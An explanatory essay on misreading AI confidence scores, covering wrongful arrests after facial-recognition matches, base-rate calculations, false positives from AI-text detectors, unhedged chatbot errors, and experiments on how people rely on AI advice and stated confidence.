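On September 17, 2023, the face-matching system at the Peppermill casino in Reno, Nevada, flagged Jason Killinger, a long-haul driver for UPS, as a man the casino had barred months earlier for sleeping on the premises. Killinger's lawyer, Terri Keyser-Cooper, writes in the original *Complaint* that the casino phoned the police and told them its software had positively identified Killinger as the barred man.

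The 100% figure comes from the arresting officer, Richard Jager, who tells Killinger on the body-camera recording that the software "says it's a 100% match", an exchange quoted in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*. The software's supplier has not been publicly named, so it is unclear what the number measured. If it was a score on a similarity scale that ends at 100, it would mean that the software rated the two faces about as alike as the scale allows. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* points out that no algorithm can match a person with 100% certainty.

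Killinger's Nevada driver's license, issued under the federal Real ID standard, had his photograph and a different name from the barred man's. He says he also offered a UPS pay stub and his vehicle's registration. Jager phoned a sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger so that fingerprints could settle his identity. The license was the best evidence against the match, but Jager suspected that it was false and that someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles had helped Killinger obtain it.

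On the recording, Jager concedes that Killinger might have a doppelgänger but argues that the software, the casino's pictures and the license photo would lead a reasonable person to conclude that all three showed the same man. These three pieces of evidence are not independent, because the software picks out faces that look alike. The pictures will therefore look alike whether the match is right or wrong.

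Fingerprints cleared Killinger. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1311* (2025) reports that this took 11 hours, several of them in handcuffs, while This Is Reno Radio (2026) reports about four hours.

Jager testified on January 22, 2026, that the arrest should never have happened. He said that a match from such software needs corroboration and that he had none. He also said that he had no training in facial recognition and that the department's custom was to accept matches from reputable businesses. He said he had made as many as hundreds of such arrests. He has since attended a training session and says he would now decide differently. The city's lawyers have indicated in court filings that the police thought the casino's software "so reliable" that officers asked the casino to help identify suspects.

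The casino settled a separate suit with Killinger for an undisclosed sum. In late March 2026, federal judge Miranda Du ruled that Jager had qualified immunity for the arrest itself, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right. Other claims against Jager remained open, including malicious prosecution and fabrication of evidence, and Du let Killinger add the city as a defendant over its training of officers. In September, Burt (2026) reported in *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance* that the American Civil Liberties Union and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, had taken up the case. By October, the city's liability depended on its training of officers, according to Burt (2026) in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*.

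In November 2026, a Kentucky judge took a stricter view of a similar arrest. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for check fraud in 2024, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. The judge held that the Constitution forbids arrests based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" and declined to grant the detective immunity at this stage of Osorio's lawsuit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

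### The "93% match" in Florida

Robert Dillon, a commercial crabber, lives in Fort Myers, Florida, more than 300 miles from Jacksonville Beach. In November 2023 a man at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. An officer played the surveillance footage on a computer and photographed the screen with a phone. In the photos, the suspect's face was blurred, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera.

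The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) gives Dillon's allegations about what followed. Scott O'Connell, the investigating officer, sent the pictures to neighboring agencies. On December 15, 2023, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied by email. According to O'Connell's notes, the sergeant said a facial recognition program had found "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon. The sergeant did not tell O'Connell how many other people the search had returned or what their scores were, and O'Connell apparently never asked.

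O'Connell phoned Dillon that afternoon. Dillon said that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. O'Connell answered that he was convinced it was him. Two later checks then gave conflicting results:

- **The photo lineup.** The restaurant's manager picked Dillon from six photographs and wrote that she was "100%" sure. She had been busy on the night and had not seen all of the man's dealings with the girl, but she knew him as a regular customer.
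- **The license plates.** Automatic cameras had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after.

The arrest warrant application included the 93% figure and the lineup. It left out the license plate search, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home, and the manager's remark that the suspect was a regular. A judge signed the warrant on August 1, 2024. Dillon spent a night in jail and pledged the title to his truck to post bond. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

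The lineup mostly repeated the search, though it looked like independent confirmation. The software had chosen Dillon because he resembled the man in the pictures, while the police chose the other five faces because they resembled Dillon. A witness who remembers the real culprit will therefore tend to pick the software's candidate, even if he is innocent. The ACLU says witnesses made this mistake in more than half of the 15 known U.S. wrongful arrests that followed incorrect face matches.

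It is unclear which system produced the score. The ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), published when Dillon sued in June, attributes the match to a statewide system run by the Pinellas County Sheriff's Office and lists that office among the defendants. The July amended complaint no longer does. Dillon seeks damages and policy changes, according to the ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach*.

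### From a similarity score to a probability

A "93% match" is a similarity score and does not mean a 7% chance of error. The chance of error also depends on how many strangers were compared and how likely the right person was to be among the people compared. The score includes neither factor, and both can change the probability greatly.

Suppose a casino has 10,000 visitors a day and compares each of them with a watch-list of 50,000 barred people. That makes 500 million comparisons. Suppose also that the software is extremely good: it never misses a barred person, and only one comparison in 100 million between strangers clears the threshold. It will still raise about five false alerts a day. With $B$ barred visitors, $V$ visitors in all, a list of length $L$ and a false match rate of $f$ per comparison, the share of correct alerts is about

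$$\frac{B}{B+V\,L\,f}$$

| Barred people who visit that day | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 5 | 91% |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| 1 | 1 | 5 | 17% |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 0% |

The software, threshold and scores are the same in every row. A vendor could truthfully claim that the system rejects 99.999999% of comparisons between strangers, and most of its alerts could still be wrong.

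Other evidence can then raise or lower the probability. Suppose one barred person in 200 carries a convincing license, pay stub and vehicle registration in someone else's name, while all other visitors carry papers in their own. On a day with 50 barred visitors, the odds that an alert is correct start at 10 to 1. Finding such papers divides those odds by 200, leaving 1 to 20, or a chance of about 5%. On a day with one barred visitor, the odds start at 1 to 5 and fall to 1 to 1,000. These figures are invented, but they show how strongly papers like Killinger's should count against a match, even one that seemed very likely beforehand.

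A police search instead compares one picture with a whole database. The Pinellas system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, mostly mugshots and driver's license photographs. The following estimates assume that each image shows a different person, and that there is a 50% chance that the database includes the suspect and the software finds him. With a false match rate of one in 100 million, an average search returns 0.5 correct matches and 0.385 false ones, so 56% of matches are correct. With a rate of one in a million, it returns 0.5 correct matches and 38.5 false ones, so only 1.3% are correct.

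The second rate may be closer to the truth for a dim picture of a screen, since vendors measure their lowest error rates on good photographs. If the software lists the closest faces without applying a threshold, it always returns names, even when the culprit isn't in the database and every name is wrong.

The same score can justify near-certainty at a passport gate. The gate compares each traveler with a single photograph, and nearly all travelers carry their own passports, so very few of the matches it accepts are false.

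### Detectors of AI-written text

Teachers who use software to detect AI-written essays face a similar problem in interpreting its scores. Turnitin, whose plagiarism checker many universities use, shows a percentage for AI writing, which it defines as the share of the text that its model attributes to AI. A score of 100% therefore means that the model flagged all of the text, not that it is certain to be right. GPTZero, a competitor, does report a probability.

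*AI Detectors Falsely Accuse Students of Cheating*, an October 2024 Bloomberg Businessweek article by Davalos and Yin, described the effects of AI detectors on students. Moira Olmsted, a student at Central Methodist University in Missouri, got a zero on an assignment after a detector flagged it as likely AI-written. She denied using AI, and the university changed her grade.

Individual accusations like this one are hard to resolve because text carries no definitive mark of who wrote it. Davalos and Yin therefore also tested GPTZero and another detector, Copyleaks, on essays they knew were human-written. They used 500 application essays that students had sent to Texas A&M University in the summer of 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The two services flagged 1% to 2% of the essays as likely AI-written, or roughly five to ten each. Some of these false results came with a reported certainty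 of nearly 100%.

An error rate of 1% sounds low, but universities check a lot of essays. When Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023, it explained that students had submitted 75,000 papers in the previous year, so a false positive rate of 1% could have meant about 750 false flags. The share of flags that are false depends on how many students use AI. Suppose that the detector catches 90% of AI-written papers:

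| AI-written papers, of 75,000 | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,500 (10%) | 6,750 | 675 | 9% |
| 750 (1%) | 675 | 743 | 52% |

Vanderbilt's calculation covers every flag, whatever its score. A university that acts only on scores near 100% would accuse fewer innocent students, but it can't know how many without the error rate at that cut-off. The Bloomberg test was too small to estimate that rate reliably.

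### Chatbots that answer without a caveat

Most chatbots convey confidence through their wording rather than a number, and readers may take an unhedged answer to be reliable. Jaźwińska and Chandrasekar of Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism measured how often AI search tools expressed doubt in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* (March 2025).

The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and gave eight AI tools an excerpt from each article, 1,600 queries in all. The tools had to identify the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The researchers used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the article in its first three results. The AI tools still answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

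ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles. It expressed doubt in only 15 of its 200 responses and never declined to answer, so at least 119 of the 134 errors, or 89%, came without a warning. Of the eight tools, only Microsoft's Copilot declined more questions than it answered. The paid tools got more answers right than their free counterparts but also more wrong, because they declined less often.

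These counts have a denominator, which the arrests lack, but they cover only one narrow task. They also don't establish whether the few caveats were informative. To test that, a study must also count caveats on correct answers, because a tool that hedged every answer would flag every error without helping anyone tell right answers from wrong ones.

*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (October 2025), a larger test by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, found even fewer refusals. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, while the assistants refused only 0.5% of the questions. Refusing is a cruder signal of uncertainty than hedging, and an assistant that answers more questions is more useful if the extra answers are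 right. The companies have since replaced the models in both tests, so the error rates are out of date.

### What the known cases leave out

The true number of wrongful arrests is unknown. The fifteen known cases are few compared with the number of searches police run, but a case usually becomes public only when the victim finds out about the software, hires a lawyer and attracts a reporter. Killinger's arrest received little coverage for more than two years. A Reno detective has testified to being ordered not to write a report after concluding that Jager had wrongly jailed Killinger.

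Long delays between an arrest and its first publicity are common. The amended complaint in Dillon's case gives both dates for twelve other people. With Killinger added, the median delay is 11 months, and the longest is almost five years, for Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma woman whom police arrested in 2021. A count made today will therefore miss many recent arrests. Osorio's arrest, for example, took place in 2024 but is missing from both that complaint and a list published by the ACLU of Georgia.

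Selection can also make the technology look worse than it is. People don't sue over correct matches, and a false match that an officer dismisses after checking a driver's license never reaches a court. The incidents show that confident errors happen and can lead to serious harm, but they don't establish how often either occurs.

These incidents also don't isolate the effect of the number. Jager had no training, a sergeant told him to make the arrest, and his department usually accepted casinos' matches. He might well have done the same if the screen had shown 88%, or no number at all. Dillon's lawyers argue that the "93% match" led to every later step of the investigation, but O'Connell also had a witness who said she was certain, and he left out evidence that pointed the other way.

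An earlier case from the same part of Florida suggests that a match can lead to an arrest without a high score. In 2015, detectives in Jacksonville were looking for a man who had sold $50 worth of crack cocaine. According to the ACLU, the software gave its match to Willie Allen Lynch a low confidence score, but an analyst still sent officers Lynch's photograph and criminal history as those of the likely culprit, and police arrested him. Lynch maintained that the match was false. To find out whether a higher score makes people more likely to accept a wrong match, researchers have to vary the score and keep everything else the same, as experiments on reliance do.

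### Records that would allow a rate

For face matching, a police force or casino could estimate the error rate if it kept the following for every search, including those that nobody acted on:

- the version of the software, the size of the database and the threshold in force;
- the picture that the operator submitted;
- every candidate that the software returned, with its score;
- what the operator passed on, in which words, and what the officer did next;
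- whether the match was correct, as established by something other than the face, such as fingerprints or a solid alibi.

These records would give the error rate above the threshold. They need to include the threshold, the software version and the picture quality, because a rate measured under one combination of these does not apply to another.

Checking every match would be expensive, but a random sample would be enough if it included matches that did not advance an investigation. A force that checks only the cases that ended in a complaint will overestimate the error rate. It may underestimate the rate if it treats every conviction as proof of a correct match, because the match itself can produce evidence of guilt, as in Dillon's lineup.

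Jails may already have done much of the checking for arrests like Killinger's, because they routinely take fingerprints. If Reno could list 300 arrests that followed a casino's match, with fingerprint results for each, and Killinger's was the only error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 1.6%. Without that list, one known error among "hundreds" of arrests is compatible with a much higher rate.

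Universities and chatbot companies would need similar records. A university could run its detector on essays from before 2022 and keep all the scores, not just those that led to an accusation. A chatbot company could have people grade a random sample of answers and record how many of the right answers and how many of the wrong ones contained a caveat. To estimate whether the wording changes what users do, it would also have to record whether they checked the answer before relying on it.

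## How people respond to confident answers

In experiments, unlike in the arrests after face matches, researchers can isolate the effect of a confidence score because they randomly assign what each person sees. The presence of an AI answer, the confidence score displayed with it, and how confidently it is worded may each change a person's judgment.

### The presence of advice

In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) compared people who could see an AI model's answers with people who could not. Their five experiments had 3,132 participants in total. Everyone got the same six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong, so the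 results show how bad advice affects people but can't be used to estimate how often AI is right. Three stronger models failed on the hardest question but often got the others right.

In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined 36% of the questions and those with it declined 6%. The live model had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the second experiment, with 310 people, used stored wrong answers. In that experiment, people without AI declined 44% of the questions and those with it declined 3%.

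The other three experiments had 812, 843 and 853 participants and also varied the stakes. Half the participants earned 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. In the fifth experiment the advice appeared automatically, while in the others participants had to ask for it. The table gives percentages of all questions, with wrong answers calculated as the remainder.

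| Experiment | Money at stake | Right, no AI | Right, AI | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Wrong, no AI | Wrong, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third | No | 28 | 10 | 17 | 1 | 55 | 89 |
| Third | Yes | 33 | 17 | 21 | 2 | 46 | 81 |
| Fourth | No | 28 | 11 | 32 | 2 | 40 | 87 |
| Fourth | Yes | 27 | 16 | 41 | 8 | 32 | 76 |
| Fifth | No | 27 | 7 | 35 | 1 | 38 | 92 |
| Fifth | Yes | 27 | 14 | 39 | 7 | 34 | 79 |

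Across the three groups without money at stake, accuracy fell from 27.5% to 9.2% when AI was available. Some participants must have given up answers they would otherwise have got right, because replacing "I don't know" with wrong guesses would not have lowered the share of right answers.

Participants rated their confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100, only in the third experiment. Without money at stake, mean confidence was 29.6 for people without AI and 75.9 for those with it. Confidence exceeded accuracy by about 2 points without AI and 66 points with it, but this comparison is rough because participants also gave ratings after questions they had declined.

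Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often and that AI would weaken this effect, but they found no sign of the weakening in any of the three experiments. When participants with AI could win or lose money, they got 5 to 7 percentage points more of the questions right, and where advice was optional they asked for it slightly less often. But under the payment rule, participants with AI in the fourth experiment lost an average of about 36 cents over six questions, compared with 3 cents for those without it.

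The paper argues that this reliance can't have been sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. Relying on it did turn out badly, but participants could judge the assistant only from their experience of other chatbots, which are right far more often. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether usually correct advice makes people stop declining to the same degree. They also did not present the same wrong answers as coming from a person or a website, so the design isolates the effect of advice, not any effect specific to AI.

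### A displayed confidence score

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares three groups of people to separate the effect of a model's stated confidence from the effect of its answer. Each of the 1,161 people in the analysis answered ten yes/no questions built from facts in an online database and gave the probability that each answer was right. They could then revise both. A control group revised without new information, a second group saw the answer of GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 or Llama 3.1, and a third saw the answer together with the model's stated confidence. The payment scheme rewarded honest probabilities.

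| Group | Accuracy, before and after | Mean confidence, before and after | Overconfidence gap, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 64.8%, 65.2% | 68.1%, 69.2% | 3.3, 4.0 |
| Answer only | 63.0%, 69.0% | 66.7%, 77.7% | 3.7, 8.7 |
| Answer and score | 62.4%, 69.9% | 68.5%, 84.5% | 6.1, 14.6 |

Comparing the first two groups shows that advice raised accuracy by 5.6 points and overconfidence by 4.2. Comparing the last two shows that the number added another 3.4 points of overconfidence. It also added about 1.4 points of accuracy, but that gain was not statistically significant.

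The confidence scores shown to people were clustered near the top of the scale and far too high. On the experiment's question pool, GPT-4o's stated confidence averaged 94%, but its accuracy was 68%. The figures were 96% and 81% for o1, and 85% and 62% for Llama 3.1. Anyone who took these scores at face value was bound to become overconfident, so the experiment shows the harm of inflated scores but not the effect of accurate ones.

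The averages also combine very different cases. Sun and colleagues split the data by whether the model's stated confidence was above 0.9 and whether the person's initial confidence was above the median. The next table shows the changes relative to the control group in percentage points, calculated by summing their regression coefficients.

| Model's confidence | Person's initial confidence | Person right at first | Model right | Accuracy: answer only | Accuracy: answer and score | Overconfidence: answer only | Overconfidence: answer and score |
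|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or below | Low | 54% | 50% | −3.8 | −2.5 | +18.8 | +22.9 |
| 0.9 or below | High | 68% | 52% | −4.9 | −3.9 | +7.1 | +4.7 |
| Above 0.9 | Low | 55% | 77% | +15.1 | +21.2 | +0.6 | +8.5 |
| Above 0.9 | High | 75% | 80% | +5.1 | +5.6 | −2.0 | +0.5 |

The model seems to have influenced people with high initial confidence. Their accuracy rose about 5 points when the model was confident and fell 4 to 5 points when it wasn't. These changes largely cancel, so the group's average accuracy hardly changed, which is why the paper describes them as "immovable".

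The third row is the best case for showing a score. These people were unsure, the model was confident, and they would have gained about 22 points by always following it. They gained 15 when they saw only the answer and 21 when they also saw the score. A six-point difference in one subgroup is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that hesitant people are more likely to accept good advice when it comes with a high score. A high score also makes them more likely to accept bad advice. When both the people and the model were unsure, the model did no better than a coin toss, yet seeing its answer still raised people's overconfidence by about 20 points.

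Participants who saw scores also became quicker at giving their first answers, before any advice appeared. All three groups were equally fast in the first round, so the difference developed over the ten rounds. Those who saw scores may have put less effort into a first answer once they expected help with the second.

### Confident wording, length and tone

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues asked 301 people to read a model's explanation of its answer and estimate how likely the answer was to be right. Each person saw 40 questions, without any confidence scores. The answers came from GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM2 and GPT-4o. The researchers sampled questions from the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

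The first 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. Their estimates barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own token probabilities on the same questions. The default explanations therefore conveyed little of the information about errors that the token probabilities contained.

The other 179 participants read explanations that began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", each in three lengths. Every question appeared about equally often in every version, so the design isolates the effects of wording and length. People's confidence rose with each step up in certainty for all three models, and it also rose with length. Long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words, compared with 9 for the versions that gave only the answer and the level of certainty.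 The extra text didn't help participants spot errors. The average AUROC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for the shortest ones, with moderate statistical evidence of no difference.

Other studies vary aspects of an answer's style that have less to do with certainty. In research summarised on Radboud University's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots* page, users rated an eloquent system that gave false information as highly as a curt one that gave correct information. The two systems differed in both fluency and accuracy. The result suggests that good prose can make up for wrong content in people's ratings, but it doesn't show whether people would act on the answers.

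A chatbot's tone also seems to affect how readily people accept what it says. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) found in *The Decision to Verify* that a warmer chatbot led people to agree more often with its wrong answers. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, describes an experiment in which Liao and Sundar found that people trusted a more conversational chatbot more, even when it gave them misinformation. A chatbot can be warm and unsure at the same time, so neither result measures the effect of stated certainty.

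Sounding too certain can also reduce people's trust. In Aalborg University's *Do you trust the chatbot*, a study of 24 people, participants found confident answers more credible and more often chose the chatbot as their main source when it sounded confident. But some lost trust when it sounded too assertive, especially if it couldn't support its claims. The study is too small to show how common each reaction is.

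### Wording that follows the model's confidence

If words affect people this strongly, a developer could have the model write "I am not sure" when its internal score is low and "I am sure" when it is high. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the effect of this with data they already had. They used the model's score to divide the questions into low, medium and high confidence, and kept only the responses in which the wording a participant happened to see matched that level. In this subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with the default explanations.

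This was a simulation, and no participant used a chatbot whose wording consistently matched its confidence. Someone who did might learn over time that "I am not sure" is informative and give it more weight, or they might stop reading the words closely.

In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also had to pick an answer themselves, and matching the wording to the confidence score did not change their accuracy. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right in 33% of cases, compared with 39% if they had kept its answer. They mostly lacked the knowledge to do better. Even when people are warned that an answer is doubtful, they need to know the right one or have some way of finding it.

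In the data from Sun and colleagues, answers with a stated confidence above 0.9 were right about 78% of the time, and the rest about 51% of the time. Recalibration would replace a displayed 85% with roughly 51%, which is about what guessing would achieve on a yes/no question. The two experiments together suggest that showing this lower figure would probably limit overconfidence, since people clearly react to numbers. Whether it would also improve their decisions is less certain, given the null result for wording.

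### Withholding answers and checking them

A system could also withhold its low-confidence answers. The yes/no experiment indirectly suggests that this would have prevented most of the added overconfidence without lowering participants' accuracy. Answers with a stated confidence of 0.9 or below made up about 36% of cases. Seeing them raised overconfidence by 13 to 16 points but did not raise accuracy (the estimated changes were −3.3 points without the score and −2.8 with it, neither clearly different from zero). When people saw no scores, nearly all of the added overconfidence came from these answers.

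That estimate assumes that people would trust the remaining answers as much as before. Someone who knows that a system shows only high-confidence answers may trust them more, and 22% of the answers above 0.9 were wrong. The cut-off worked because stated confidence helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones on these questions. If a model's scores were saturated near 1, the cut-off would withhold almost nothing.

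Tools for checking answers have produced mixed results. Liao and Sundar found that a verification website can make users more sceptical of a chatbot's answers. Yazan and colleagues found that people kept relying on the chatbot even though they had fact-checking tools, and that some participants always checked while others never did. The two findings are compatible if the tools help mainly the people who open them. In the second study, participants who consulted additional AI sources tended to be more accurate, but they chose to do so and may have been more careful to begin with.

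### The cost of too much hedging

A hedge is useful only if it makes people doubt the answers that are more likely to be wrong. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 yes/no questions right. Suppose also that users accept every unhedged answer, but ignore every hedged one and rely on their own knowledge instead. In the middle row, the model hedges 200 answers, half of them wrong.

| Answers hedged | User who is right 60% of the time alone | User who is right 35% of the time alone |
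|---|---|---|
| None | 800 right | 800 right |
| 200 | 820 right | 770 right |
| All 1,000 | 600 right | 350 right |

Selective hedging helps the first user and harms the second, because the model is right on half of the hedged questions and only the first user can do better than that. If either user looked up the 200 hedged answers in a reliable source, they would end up with 900 right. Hedging everything harms both users unless they check every answer.

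The harm a caveat can do depends on how readily people ignore advice. Earlier research on human advisers, which Marcoccia and colleagues cite, found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's opinion, even when moving halfway would make them more accurate. In the yes/no experiment, when the model was confident, its answer alone raised unsure participants' accuracy by 15 points. They would have lost that gain if a caveat had led them to ignore the answer.
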